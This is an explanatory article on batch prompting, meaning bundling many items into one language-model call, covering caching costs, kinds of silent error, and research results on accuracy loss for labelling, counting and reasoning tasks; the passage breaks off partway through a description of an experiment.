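# How bundling many items into one model call changes errors and what checks can detect

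## What is bundling, and how are its errors counted?

Bundling means putting several items into one request to a language model and asking for an answer about each. People bundle when they have thousands of survey comments to label, exam answers to grade or invoices to read, and a separate request for each would cost too much or take too long. Researchers usually call it batch prompting, after *Batch Prompting* by Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023), the first paper on the method.

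An item is one unit of the data, such as a comment or an invoice. A bundled call is one request whose prompt (the text sent to the model) contains several items and whose output gives an answer for each. The bundle size is the number of items in the call. A single-item call is the baseline for every comparison. An item's slot is its position in the bundle, and its neighbours are the other items in the bundle.

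A shop that sorts messages from customers might send this prompt, with a bundle size of four:

```
Label each message as complaint, praise or question.
Return a JSON list with the id and label of every message.

[1] The parcel came two days late and the box was torn.
[2] The new app is much easier to use.
[3] How do I change my delivery address?
[4] Great, another late parcel. Thanks a lot.
```

JSON is a text format for structured data that programs can read. A correct output would be:

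```
[{"id": 1, "label": "complaint"},
 {"id": 2, "label": "praise"},
 {"id": 3, "label": "question"},
 {"id": 4, "label": "complaint"}]
```

This call asks for one answer per item. A bundled call can instead ask for one total over all the items ("How many of these messages are complaints?"), which leaves no record of how the model judged each message. It can also ask several questions about each item, such as the type of message, the product and the urgency. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) call this variable stacking and treat the number of variables per call as a separate choice from the number of texts per prompt. Using both multiplies the reduction in calls. Coding 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 calls at one text and one variable per call. Bundling 25 texts reduces that to 16,000 calls, and stacking the four variables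 reduces it to 4,000, each with 100 answers.

### Other uses of the word "batch"

Model providers also use the name "batch" for a delayed-processing service, in which a customer submits a large set of separate requests and collects the answers within 24 hours, at half price. According to Anthropic's *Batch processing*, a set can hold up to 100,000 requests, and the system handles each one independently, "with no data leakage between requests". OpenAI's *Batch API* offers the same discount for up to 50,000 requests. Results may come back in a different order, so the customer gives each request an identifier, which the provider's software attaches to the result. In a bundled call, the model has to write the identifier itself and can get it wrong. Customers can also combine the two methods by submitting bundled calls as requests in the set.

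Servers in the data centre also group requests, often from different customers, to keep the processors busy. No text passes between these requests, but the grouping can still change an answer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) traces the effect to rounding. The size of the group changes how the processor splits up long sums, and adding rounded numbers in a different order gives slightly different results. When two words are almost equally likely, that small difference can decide which one the model writes. According to *CoRun* (2026), which describes a system for removing this variation, the same prompt can produce different text even when the user fixes the random seed. A single-item call sent twice may therefore return two different labels. Anyone measuring how often bundling changes an answer first needs to know how often the answer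 changes when the same single-item call is repeated.

### What bundling saves, and what caching saves without it

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Suppose the instruction, with its definitions and worked examples, takes 2,000 tokens and each item takes 50. A single-item call then needs 2,050 input tokens. With a bundle size of 25, each item's share of the instruction is 80 tokens, so input per item falls to 130 tokens, a cut of 94%.

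That sum holds only if the customer pays full price for the instruction every time, which is often no longer true. With prefix caching, the provider saves the result of processing the start of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for reused tokens on most of its recent models, and a twentieth on several of the newest, including GPT-6.2 Astra. On GPT-5.6 and later models, the shared text must be at least 1,024 tokens long, so a 2,000-token instruction qualifies. Anthropic's *Pricing* also lists a tenth as the usual rate, but a twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2.

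The table gives the input cost per item in the example, in full-price tokens. It leaves out the 25% surcharge for saving the instruction the first time, which is negligible over thousands of calls.

| Bundle size | No caching | Cached at a tenth | Cached at a twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,050 | 250 | 150 |
| 5 | 450 | 90 | 70 |
| 10 | 250 | 70 | 60 |
| 25 | 130 | 58 | 54 |
| 100 | 70 | 52 | 51 |

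OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.02 per million cached ones. At those prices, reading 100,000 such items in single-item calls costs $41.00 without caching and $5.00 with it. Reading them in bundles of 25 costs $2.60 without caching and $1.16 with it. Caching alone therefore saves 94% as much as bundling alone, while keeping each item in its own prompt. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the response is identical to the one the model would give without caching.

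Output costs further weaken the case for bundling. Luna's output tokens cost $1.20 per million, six times as much as its input tokens, and the model has to write an answer for every item whether or not the items are bundled. If it writes 300 tokens of reasoning per item, the output for 100,000 items costs $36, which is 15 times the $2.40 difference between cached single-item calls and uncached bundles. Bundling reduces the output cost only if the model reasons less about each item when it has many to answer.

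For caching to work, the instruction must come first and be identical in every call, down to the last character. A saved prefix becomes available only once the first response has started, so a thousand calls sent at the same moment may all miss it. In Anthropic's delayed-processing service, which charges half price, customers typically find a saved prefix for 30% to 98% of requests. On a model that charges a tenth of the normal price for reused tokens, a single-item call in the example would then cost the equivalent of 148 full-price tokens at a 98% hit rate and 930 at 30%. An uncached bundle of 25 costs 65 per item in the same service.

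Bundling also reduces the number of calls, which helps customers whose provider limits requests per minute. The usual argument for bundling is that it saves money, but some published savings assume that instructions are billed at full price. Pipal and colleagues estimate that bundling and stacking reduce the cost of coding 100,000 tweets on four variables from about $337 to under $50 with a mid-priced model. They attribute the saving to sending the instructions once instead of with every call, and do not mention caching. Very large bundles can raise the price. Anthropic charges five times as much per token on Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model, once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens.

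### How one item can affect another

A language model writes from left to right, one token at a time, and computes each new token from all the text before it. In a single-item call that text consists of the instruction, the item and whatever the model has written about it so far. In a bundled call it includes every other item as well, along with the answers that the model has already given. Let I stand for the instruction, x₁ to xₙ for the items and a₁ to aₙ for the answers. A single-item call draws its answer to item k from the distribution

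P(aₖ | I, xₖ)

while a bundled call that answers the items in order draws it from

P(aₖ | I, x₁, …, xₙ, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁).

The model's design does not guarantee that these two distributions are equal. If they were equal for every item, the task would be separable, and bundling would affect only cost. When they differ, an item can flip, meaning that the decision on it changes even though only its slot, its neighbours or their order has changed. Mistakes can also spread, as Cheng and colleagues suspected, because the model computes each answer from text that includes any earlier wrong answers.

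Prefix caching depends on the same left-to-right order. As the model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them when it writes. The results for a token depend only on the text up to that point, so a provider can reuse the instruction's results no matter which item follows. In a bundled call, every answer comes after all of the items, so any item can affect any answer.

Pipal and colleagues suggest that neighbouring tweets can help a model distinguish one topic from another. But a tweet's label then depends partly on which other tweets are in the same call.

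### Per-item accuracy and whole-bundle success

Per-item accuracy is the share of items, across all bundles, that the model answers correctly. Whole-bundle success is the share of calls whose entire output is correct or, if the call asks for a total, whose total is correct. The same answers can score high on the first measure and low on the second. If each item is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all n items are right with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.98, this is about 0.60 for a bundle of 25 items and 0.13 for a bundle of 100, even though per-item accuracy is the same in both cases.

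If a model gets 98% of single items right and its errors are independent, 25 separate calls will all be right about 60% of the time. A lower success rate for whole bundles is therefore not by itself evidence that bundling harms any item. To test for harm, the whole-bundle success rate should be compared with pⁿ, where p is the accuracy on single-item calls and n is the number of items in the bundle. Suppose the same model gets bundles of 25 entirely right only 40% of the time. Under independence, that corresponds to a per-item accuracy of 0.40 to the power 1/25, or 96.4%. Bundling has then lowered per-item accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points, far less than the 58-point difference between 98% and 40%.

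Assuming that errors are independent gives a baseline, but real errors may well cluster. If 100 calls with 25 items each produce 50 wrong answers among the 2,500, per-item accuracy is 98%. Whole-bundle success is 50% if the wrong answers fall in 50 different calls, but 98% if they all come from two calls in which the model attached every answer to the wrong item. Neither measure can therefore be calculated from the other alone.

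Clustering also means that many items can provide very little evidence. Pipal and colleagues tested bundle sizes up to 1,000, but only 783 of their tweets had a label for stance, so the largest bundle size put all of them into one call. An accuracy figure from that call covers hundreds of items but gives only one observation of whether a call goes wrong.

Errors can cancel in a total. If a model misses one complaint and mistakes one question for a complaint, its count of complaints is still correct. For example, if 12 of 25 messages are complaints and the model judges each message correctly with probability 0.98, the count is right about 64% of the time, while all 25 labels are right about 60% of the time. A correct total is therefore weaker evidence than a correct list, and a wrong total doesn't show where the mistake is.

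### Four kinds of error

An answer can be wrong in a single-item call or a bundled one. Bundling adds ways for a call to omit answers, return too many or match them to the wrong items. The examples in the table refer to the shop's four messages.

| Error | Meaning | Example | Why it can pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | The answer belongs to the right item but is incorrect | Message 4, which is sarcastic, gets "praise" | "Praise" is a permitted label |
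| Omission | An item, or a required part of its answer, is missing | The output has no entry for message 3 | The program does not count the entries |
| Fabrication | The output contains an item or a value that nothing in the input supports | The output has an entry for a message 5 | The program stores every entry it receives |
| Misalignment | An answer is attached to the wrong item | Messages 2 and 3 get each other's labels | Every id and every label is valid |

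A failure is silent when the output is well formed and triggers no warning. Whether a failure is silent depends on the checker (the program, model or person that inspects the output) as much as on the error. The first program in *Bulk prompts*, a class tutorial on sorting names with a language model, asks for a plain list of labels without ids and pairs them with the names by order. For four Minnesota sports teams, the Twins, Vikings, Timberwolves and Wild, the correct labels are baseball, football, basketball and "Other". If the model leaves out "football", the program files the Vikings under basketball and the Timberwolves under "Other", and it drops the Wild because Python's pairing function stops at the end of the shorter list. All three remaining labels are permitted, so no warning appears, and the model's one omission becomes two misalignments and a lost item in the data. The tutorial's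 next version compares the number of labels with the number of names and rejects the output if they differ.

Counting entries cannot reveal a wrong value or a swap. Checking the output against a schema, a machine-readable description of its required fields and types, also misses these errors if the wrong answer has the right type. Finding them takes information from outside the output: the original item, a second judgement of it, or a sentinel item, which is a test item with a known answer that the user places in the bundle.

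It is sometimes impossible to tell the type of error from the output. If messages 2 and 3 come back with each other's labels, the model may have mixed up the messages or misjudged both. With only three possible labels, either error could produce the same output. If the task were to copy out order numbers, a number from message 2 beside the id of message 3 would show that the model had mixed them up.

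## How much accuracy is lost on simple items as the bundle grows?

In the first experiments on bundling, small bundles reduced accuracy little. Cheng and colleagues put two, three, four or six items into each call to Codex, an early OpenAI model. On three tasks that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another or how positive a film review is, accuracy with bundles ranged from 0.4 percentage points above that of single-item calls to 2.2 points below. These figures slightly overstate how well bundling works, because they are for the best bundle size on each dataset. At six items, accuracy dropped markedly on four of the five datasets for which Cheng and colleagues plotted every size.

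Longer items lost more accuracy as the bundle grew. In a test with questions about tables, the table descriptions averaged 24, 58 or 216 tokens. The longest descriptions gave the best accuracy in single-item calls but lost the most with bundling.

Some early results showed gains from bundling. *Optimized Batch Prompting for Cost-effective LLMs* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to decide whether two database records describe the same thing. Bundles of eight scored higher than single-item calls on five of eight datasets, by 10 points on one of them, and one to two points lower on the other three. But the prompt included one worked example per item, so a bundled call had eight examples and a single-item call had only one. The extra examples may explain the gains.

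### Labelling tweets in bundles of up to 1,000

Pipal and colleagues tested much larger bundles on newer models. They had eight models label 3,962 tweets about content moderation, using nine bundle sizes from 1 to 1,000 tweets. Two trained research assistants had already labelled the same tweets. Each prompt asked one question about every tweet and gave two worked examples per label.

As the bundle grew from 1 item to 100, average accuracy fell by less than two points for six of the eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5, three of Google's Gemini models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Haiku lost at most 1.1 points at any size. The five Gemini and Qwen models lost three to four points at 1,000 items.

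OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points of accuracy at bundle sizes of 250 and above, and many of their outputs could not be parsed. No other model had a parse failure rate above 1.5% at any size. GPT-5-nano's accuracy began to slip at a bundle size of five. The two GPT-5 models were the only ones that reasoned before answering, because their reasoning cannot be switched off, though it was set to low. They were also the only ones run at temperature 1, which makes a model's choice of words more random. The cause of their drop in accuracy is therefore unclear.

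The average also hides large differences between the four questions. The last column of the table gives the number of calls needed to cover all the tweets in bundles of 1,000.

| Question | Tweets | Possible labels | Change at large bundle sizes | Calls at size 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tweet about content moderation? | 3,179 | 2 | Most models lost 5–9 points by size 1,000 | 4 |
| Does it treat moderation as a problem or a solution? | 1,500 | 3 | Losses of 2–5 points | 2 |
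| What is its stance on Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts? | 783 | 3 | No clear trend | 1 |
| What is its topic? | 611 | 6 | Several models gained | 1 |

The gain on topics may occur because neighbouring tweets help, as the authors suggest, but at size 1,000 it is based on a single call per model.

Over all four questions, a model's score comes from 62 calls at size 100 but only eight at size 1,000. One unreadable output at size 1,000 can remove almost a third of the relevance labels, or every topic label. Each condition ran only once, with the tweets in one fixed order. The small losses at size 100 are therefore much better established than the exact losses at size 1,000.

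Pipal and colleagues call bundle sizes of 25 to 100 safe for most current models. They point out that the loss is smaller than the rate of disagreement between the human coders, which was 6% to 21%. This comparison helps show the size of the loss, but bundling adds errors to those a model already makes on single items. A loss of two points also matters more if the new errors are all in the same direction. For example, if a model labels more tweets as relevant as the bundle grows, estimates of the share of relevant tweets will rise.

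### Asking more questions about each item

The same team also varied the number of questions per tweet, asking 4, 10 or 25 in bundles of 25 tweets. They scored only the original four questions and used the others, such as whether the tweet was sarcastic, to add to the model's workload.

Compared with asking one question per call, asking 10 lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points for every model except GPT-5-nano. Asking 25 lowered it by between 1.6 and 6.1 points for seven of the models, and by 15.5 points for GPT-5-nano. Extra questions lowered accuracy by about the same amount with 250 items in the bundle, so the losses from more items and from more questions seem to add up rather than multiply.

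More questions also make the prompt longer. Excluding the tweets, the 25-question prompt had about 5,700 tokens and the four-question prompt about 2,300. To separate the effect of length from that of the number of questions, the team padded the four-question prompt to 5,700 tokens with background text on content moderation. All eight models scored about as well as they had with the short version.

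The paper concludes that handling many classification schemes at once causes the harm. But the padded prompt asked for only 100 answers, while the 25-question prompt asked for 625, so the amount of writing could also be the cause.

### Results on other tasks and models

Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, tested bundles of ten items on 34 political-science tasks, using five models that run on a laptop. Compared with single-item calls, bundling changed the average F1 score by between −0.025 and +0.010, depending on the model, with unusable outputs counted as failures. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cases given a label that really belong to it with the share of cases belonging to that label that the model finds.

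Some results were much worse than those averages. Gemma 4 26B, one of Google's open models, returned unusable output for 72% of the items in a task on Mexican freedom-of-information requests. A failure of that size on one task can lower an average over 34 tasks by only about 0.02. In single-item calls, 0.064% of all outputs were unusable.

Larger models can fail this way too. In a separate test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 returned unusable output for 68% of the items in a task on news stories about protests when they were bundled in tens, and for 40% when they were bundled in twenties. A limit on output length may have contributed. Hilbig capped GPT-5.5's single-item outputs at 2,000 tokens, and if the same cap applied to bundled calls, the answers for ten items had to fit in the space allowed for one. That would not explain why the failure rate on this task fell between 10 and 20 items, although it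 rose on most of the other tasks with high failure rates.

An accuracy curve can look flat because it leaves out the items that failed. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), the F1 score stayed at 82% to 83% as the bundle size rose from 10 to 50, while the share of items with no prediction rose from 2.9% to 41.5%. If those failures were spread evenly across the labels and counted as misses, the model could have found at most 58.5% of the true cases, and its F1 score would have been about 74% even with no other mistakes. The reported score must therefore leave out the failed items or fill them in by some other means.

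Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, had two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort the titles of bills in the US Congress into 21 policy areas. They gave the models 1, 10, 100, 500 or 1,000 titles per call and tried eight versions of the prompt with different amounts of explanation. Performance fell substantially at 1,000 titles, especially with GPT-4o.

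Single-item calls were not the most accurate choice in more than half of the combinations, and the authors take this as a reason to bundle. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with five bundle sizes, single-item calls would not be the most accurate in about 80% of the combinations even if bundle size made no difference.

Their second task was to judge whether survey answers were emotional or neutral, in bundles of up to 300. With Gemini, the wording of the prompt mattered a lot in single-item calls and very little in larger bundles. This may be because the other answers in a bundle give the model something to compare each answer with.

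Smaller models can handle fewer items per call. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (Xu, Zhao and Xie, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 model in three sizes (4, 14 and 32 billion parameters) on bundles of 1 to 64 items, with reasoning switched off. When the models sorted news articles into four topics, accuracy was stable or slightly lower below 16 items, then fell steeply. The smallest model's accuracy fell furthest, and above 50 items it began to produce repetitive or malformed text. On school maths problems, the decline began at about 8 items.

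Some database systems now call a language model on every row of a table, so database researchers have measured bundling too. *Low-Latency Semantic Processing with Optimal Prompt-Level Batching* (Qu, Madden and Li, 2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning switched off. Accuracy stayed flat from 1 to 100 items per call when the models judged the sentiment of film reviews or detected irony and emotion in tweets. It was also stable in a much heavier task, searching for 41 types of clause in contracts of about 9,800 tokens each, with up to ten contracts per call.

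These tests could easily have missed a small loss in accuracy. Each task had 100 documents, so a single document changes accuracy on the labelling tasks by one percentage point, and the result at a bundle size of 100 comes from a single call.

Qu and colleagues recommend bundles of eight for speed. Each call carried a fixed delay of very roughly a second, and bundles of eight typically saved 89% as much waiting time as the best size did. A user who wants speed therefore has little reason to use sizes where the evidence on accuracy is thin, and a user who can send many calls at the same time may not need bundles.

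Other system builders are more cautious. The developers of Sema, another database system, found that documents in the same prompt can interfere with each other and lower quality, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge. The system in *Continuous Prompts* (2025), which processes streams of text, measures accuracy at several bundle sizes before choosing one, because the loss varies with the operation and the data. Xu and colleagues do much the same with a sample of 256 items per dataset. Such a test can find a bundle size that maintains average accuracy, but it can't show whether each item keeps its answer. *Judged in Company* (2026) finds that accuracy understates how many individual decisions change.

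### Exact totals over as many as 2,000 items

Results look far worse when a model has to give one exact total for the whole bundle. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested sixteen models on eight such tasks. In seven, the model had to count items such as positive film reviews, odd numbers, paragraphs in English or names of people. In the eighth, it had to solve simple additions and subtractions and report the sum of the answers.

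To find items that the models could easily handle one at a time, the researchers tested nine of the models on up to 2,500 items per task in single-item calls. They kept only the items that all nine got right, which were between 88% and nearly 100% of those tested. They did not test the other seven models this way, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but expected them to do about as well. They then drew five bundles for each size and task, with sizes from 2 to 2,000 items, or up to 200 for the longer news articles. A call succeeded only if the total was exactly right, and a model had up to three more tries if its output was invalid.

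Success rates fell slightly as the bundle grew to somewhere between 20 and 100 items, dropped noticeably above 200 and were below 20% at 2,000. No model succeeded more than 40% of the time at 1,000 items or more.

Averaged over all tasks and sizes, GPT-5 succeeded in 82% of calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 80%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 60% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 38%. Models that reason before answering did much better than closely related models that do not. DeepSeek R1 succeeded in 67.5% of calls and DeepSeek V3 in 39%, while the reasoning version of Qwen3 succeeded in 69% and the non-reasoning version in 38%. GPT-5-nano did badly on large bundles of tweets but beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 here with 66.5%, so a model's performance on one kind of bundled task evidently does not reliably predict its performance on another.

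### How a tiny error rate ruins a total

Pipal and colleagues measured per-item accuracy and found that most of the models that labelled tweets lost only a few points at 1,000 items. Chen and colleagues measured whole-bundle success and found that no model gave the right total even half of the time at the same size. These results are compatible because, under the independence baseline, an error rate of 0.1% per item leaves only 37% of 1,000-item bundles free of error.

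The table shows the baseline predictions for three error rates. It also gives the chance of a correct total if each error is equally likely to add or subtract one, because errors in a count can cancel.

| Error rate per item | Outcome | 100 items | 1,000 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Every item right | 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.01% | Total right | 99% | 91% | 83% |
| 0.1% | Every item right | 90% | 37% | 14% |
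| 0.1% | Total right | 91% | 47% | 31% |
| 1% | Every item right | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | Total right | 47% | 13% | 9% |

Suppose a model gives the right total for 20% of its 2,000-item bundles. If errors never cancel, its error rate is 0.08% per item. If they cancel as in the table, the rate is about 0.2%. Both estimates are too high if the model also makes mistakes when adding up the items. Errors this rare would be too few to notice in the tweet study, where 0.1% of the relevance labels is about three tweets.

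The filter that Chen and colleagues applied does not rule out such a small error rate. A model that gets an item right 999 times out of 1,000 will almost always pass a single trial on it. Their success curve could therefore look much as it does even if the models handled each item as well in a bundle as on its own. Testing whether bundling lowers accuracy would require enough repeated single-item calls to measure error rates this small.

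Cancellation may also help explain why arithmetic was the weakest of the eight tasks. Errors in a count of film reviews can easily offset each other, but wrong answers to different sums almost never do. Adding up hundreds of long numbers is also hard in itself.

Independent errors do not explain all of the losses, however. When Chen and colleagues asked for an answer to every item as well as the total, errors clustered heavily, and one model's failed calls contained more than 100 wrong answers on average. In the tweet study, the models also judged individual tweets less accurately in very large bundles. Their per-item accuracy on relevance fell by five to nine points, which the baseline cannot explain.

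### Number of items or length of text?

A bigger bundle is also a longer prompt, and models often do worse on long prompts. Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of items by adding irrelevant text to every item, which raised the average length from about 136 tokens to 326. Success rates stayed about the same when the number of items was unchanged. It made little difference whether the extra text came before, after or inside the item.

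They also compared how strongly success correlated with the number of items and with total prompt length. The correlation was −0.61 for the number of items and −0.37 for length, where −1 means that success always falls as the other quantity rises. Among calls with the same number of items, the correlation with length was close to zero, even though they had added bundles of the longest and the shortest items in each dataset.

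For exact totals, the number of items clearly matters more than the length of the text. The independence baseline, which depends only on the number of items, also predicts this, so the stronger correlation does not show that a model gets worse at each item as more are added.

The padding was also easy to ignore, because it was the same few sentences about grass, sky and sun, repeated seven times between markers that labelled them as irrelevant. With a long contract, the model has to read the text to find the answer. The contract test by Qu and colleagues is closer to that situation, and there the F1 score held steady up to ten contracts, or almost 100,000 tokens. The early Codex results, where 216-token items were already a problem in bundles of six or fewer, no longer seem to be a good guide to what current models can read.

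## What happens when each item needs several steps of reasoning?

A model can label a tweet with few or no intermediate steps, but writing out the steps for a competition maths problem can take thousands of tokens. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out these steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Providers bill the tokens in the trace, called reasoning tokens, as output, so on hard problems they usually make up most of the cost.

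When a call bundles several problems, the model has to cover them all in one reasoning trace, and it writes less about each than it would in a single-item call. Even with caching available, bundling can save a lot of money by shortening the reasoning. Studies disagree about how bundling affects accuracy.

### Competition problems in one prompt

*REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on seven benchmarks by putting several problems into one prompt and telling the model to answer them one by one. Each problem appeared once in every position, so none had the advantage of always coming first.

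The table shows the per-item accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from early 2025. The number of problems in each call is in brackets.

| Benchmark | Type of problem | Alone | Smallest bundle | Largest bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 96.2% | 96.1% (3) | 95.8% (12) |
| MATH500 | Competition maths, mixed difficulty | 97.0% | 94.2% (3) | 88.8% (9) |
| AMC 2023 | Competition maths | 93.8% | 88.8% (3) | 69.6% (9) |
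| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 70.2% | 70.5% (2) | 60.7% (5) |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 63.4% | 50.5% (2) | 33.8% (5) |
| AIME 2024 | Harder competition maths | 81.7% | 66.7% (2) | 31.3% (5) |
| AIME 2025 | Harder competition maths | 68.8% | 55.0% (2) | 22.0% (5) |

R1's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 81.7% in single-item calls to an average of 52.5% in bundles of two to five problems, but its accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 96%. These are per-item figures, so under the independence baseline they should not fall. Because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, the drop from 54.2% with four problems to 31.3% with five is less certain than the overall decline.

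OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also did much worse on bundled AIME problems. The paper's averages for these three models do not match the results it reports for each bundle size, so the exact losses are unclear.

A model's score on single problems poorly predicted its score on bundles. DeepSeek has trained smaller models on R1's traces, including one with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. On MATH500, the 7-billion model scored 93.0% on single problems and 49.4% in bundles of nine, while the 32-billion model scored 94.6% and 85.0%. Another team trained a version of the 7-billion model to reason more briefly. That version scored lower than the original on single problems, at 88.2%, but much higher in bundles of nine, at 66.0%.

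Running out of output tokens does not explain most of the losses, at least for these two DeepSeek models. When Pan and colleagues raised the output limit from 32,000 tokens to 128,000, each model's average accuracy on bundled AIME 2024 problems changed by less than half a point.

### Skipped problems and later slots

Pan and colleagues sorted the failures on AIME 2024 into six types: output cut off at the limit, endless repetition, the wrong format, skipped questions, reasoning errors, and summary errors, in which the final answers don't match the trace. R1's failures were mostly skipped questions and reasoning errors. Pan and colleagues describe these two types as 42% of the degradation, but the figure is more likely a share of all answers, because 47.5% of R1's answers were wrong and the other types were rare or absent. A smaller model, Light-R1-7B, more often repeated itself endlessly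 or reached the output limit.

In one example of skipping, the 7-billion-parameter model received two problems and answered only the first. In an example of a summary error, the same model calculated that there were 294 paths across a grid, but then wrote a final solution to a different puzzle, about arranging the letters of a word, and gave 12 as the answer. Counting the answers would reveal the skipped problem but not the summary error.

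Accuracy was highest for problems early in the bundle and fell towards the end. The 7-billion-parameter model spent much of its reasoning on the first problem, whereas R1 shortened its reasoning on the first problem when others followed. Models also did better when the easy problems came first. Pan and colleagues suggest that a hard problem at the start leads to a long, repetitive reasoning trace that interferes with later problems. They ranked difficulty by how often the 7-billion-parameter model failed each problem, which someone with new problems would not know.

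Newer models neglect later problems too, at least when tokens are scarce. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including two versions of DeepSeek-V4, exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths problems. The prompt stated how many points each problem was worth and set one limit on reasoning tokens for the whole exam.

The models mostly worked through the problems in prompt order, and point values had almost no influence. The correlation between a problem's position and the amount of reasoning it received was −0.17 with five problems and −0.48 with 20. In the 20-problem exams, 44% to 69% of problems received no reasoning, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on an average of 4.5 problems when given 10 and only 4.7 when given 20.

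Fan and colleagues asked for the final answers in a separate turn, after the reasoning ended. A model can therefore return a well-formed answer to a problem it never worked on, which is a silent failure. Their percentages do not apply directly to ordinary bundled calls, which seldom have such a tight limit.

### A study in which bundling helped

*Reasoning Under Constraint* (Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues, 2025) found almost the opposite. It tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 on 13 benchmarks, with bundles of 5, 10 and 15 problems. From one problem per call to 15, reasoning tokens per problem fell by 76%, from 2,950 to 710, while average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%.

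Their explanation is that reasoning models overthink. When R1 was asked by itself the question of joining the last letters of the words in "Oswaldo José Luis Sheldon Tara", it found the right answer, "oésna", within a few hundred tokens. It then kept checking for more than 5,000 tokens, partly over whether "é" counts as "e", until the call timed out without an answer. When the same question was bundled with similar ones, R1 answered it correctly and briefly. On five number puzzles, R1 wrote "wait" 21 times when it received them one at a time and once when it received them together.

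Srivastava and colleagues scored a timeout as a wrong answer. This is fair from the viewpoint of a user, who gets nothing from a call that times out, but some of the gain may come from avoiding timeouts, which a retry or a longer time limit might also fix. They don't report how many calls timed out, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The samples were also small. Each benchmark had 100 problems, so bundles of 15 took only seven calls per model. The paper's confidence intervals treat answers as independent even when they come from the same call, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Even the published intervals for o1's accuracy overlap, at 75.0% ± 2.2 points when problems were sent one at a time and 77.1% ± 1.8 points in bundles of 15.

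There are also problems in the results themselves:

- **Math and BBEH.** In single-item calls, o1 scores 88% on Math, a set of competition problems, and 42% on BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. R1's scores are 42% and 80%. R1 scored 97% on similar maths problems in the test by Pan and colleagues, so its two accuracy columns look swapped. A swap would not change the averages, but neither column is safe to quote for R1.
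- **SciTab.** On this test of claims about scientific tables, R1 jumps from 71% alone to 98% in bundles of five, while o1 stays at 70%. R1's gain on this one benchmark supplies a quarter of the overall rise from 75.0% to 78.2%.
- **Token counts.** The results have 16 columns, because one benchmark has four scores. In 14 of them, the average reasoning-token counts for R1 and o1 have the same decimals at every bundle size. On GSM8K, for example, the single-item averages are 1,777.57 and 1,792.57. Two unrelated averages would match this way about once in a hundred times, so these are very unlikely to be independent measurements.

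The prompt's instruction to "answer cheaply and efficiently" may also have shortened the reasoning, but it probably does not explain the whole reduction. When Srivastava and colleagues asked R1 to use at most 100 reasoning tokens on a number puzzle, its reasoning fell by 45% and its accuracy by 12 points. Bundles of five cut its reasoning by 75% with no loss of accuracy. But the reasoning figures come from the same doubtful token counts, so the claim that bundling shortens reasoning needs evidence from another source.

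### How quickly reasoning shrinks

*ConPress* (Deng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested two small reasoning models by adding the question "1+1=?" after a maths problem. The models wrote 43% and 49% less reasoning about the original problem. A harder second question had about the same effect, so the models were not simply saving tokens for difficult work. Adding a plain statement instead of a question cut reasoning by only 15% and 9%, and asking for concise reasoning cut it by 23% and 25%.

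With eight problems in the prompt, one model shortened its reasoning by 67% and the other by 63%. Accuracy fell gradually as problems were added, and it fell more for the model that shortened its reasoning more.

Much of the reasoning lost in bundled calls was evidently unnecessary. Deng and colleagues collected short reasoning traces from bundled calls, kept only those that led to correct answers, and trained the models on them. One of the models then used 60% fewer tokens on MATH500 problems given one at a time and was as accurate as before. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, it used 34% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 2.4 points.

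Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, measured how reasoning shrinks for each problem and which problems then fail. They tested seven open models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on eight datasets. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They gave each model every problem three times in single-item calls and kept only the problems that it solved all three times.
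2. They combined the remaining problems, always from the same dataset, into bundles of 3, 6, 10 or 20. They left out size 20 for GPQA and AIME, whose traces are long.
3. They compared each problem's accuracy in bundles with its accuracy in a fresh set of single-item calls.
4. For the open models, they labelled the problems Q01, Q02 and so on, and told the model to name the label whenever it turned to a problem. They could then count the reasoning tokens spent on each one.

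The fresh calls in step 3 matter because the selection lets through some problems that the model doesn't solve reliably. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time has a 51% chance of solving it three times out of three. If the researchers had taken 100% as the starting accuracy, accuracy on those problems would have seemed to drop in bundles even if bundling had no effect.

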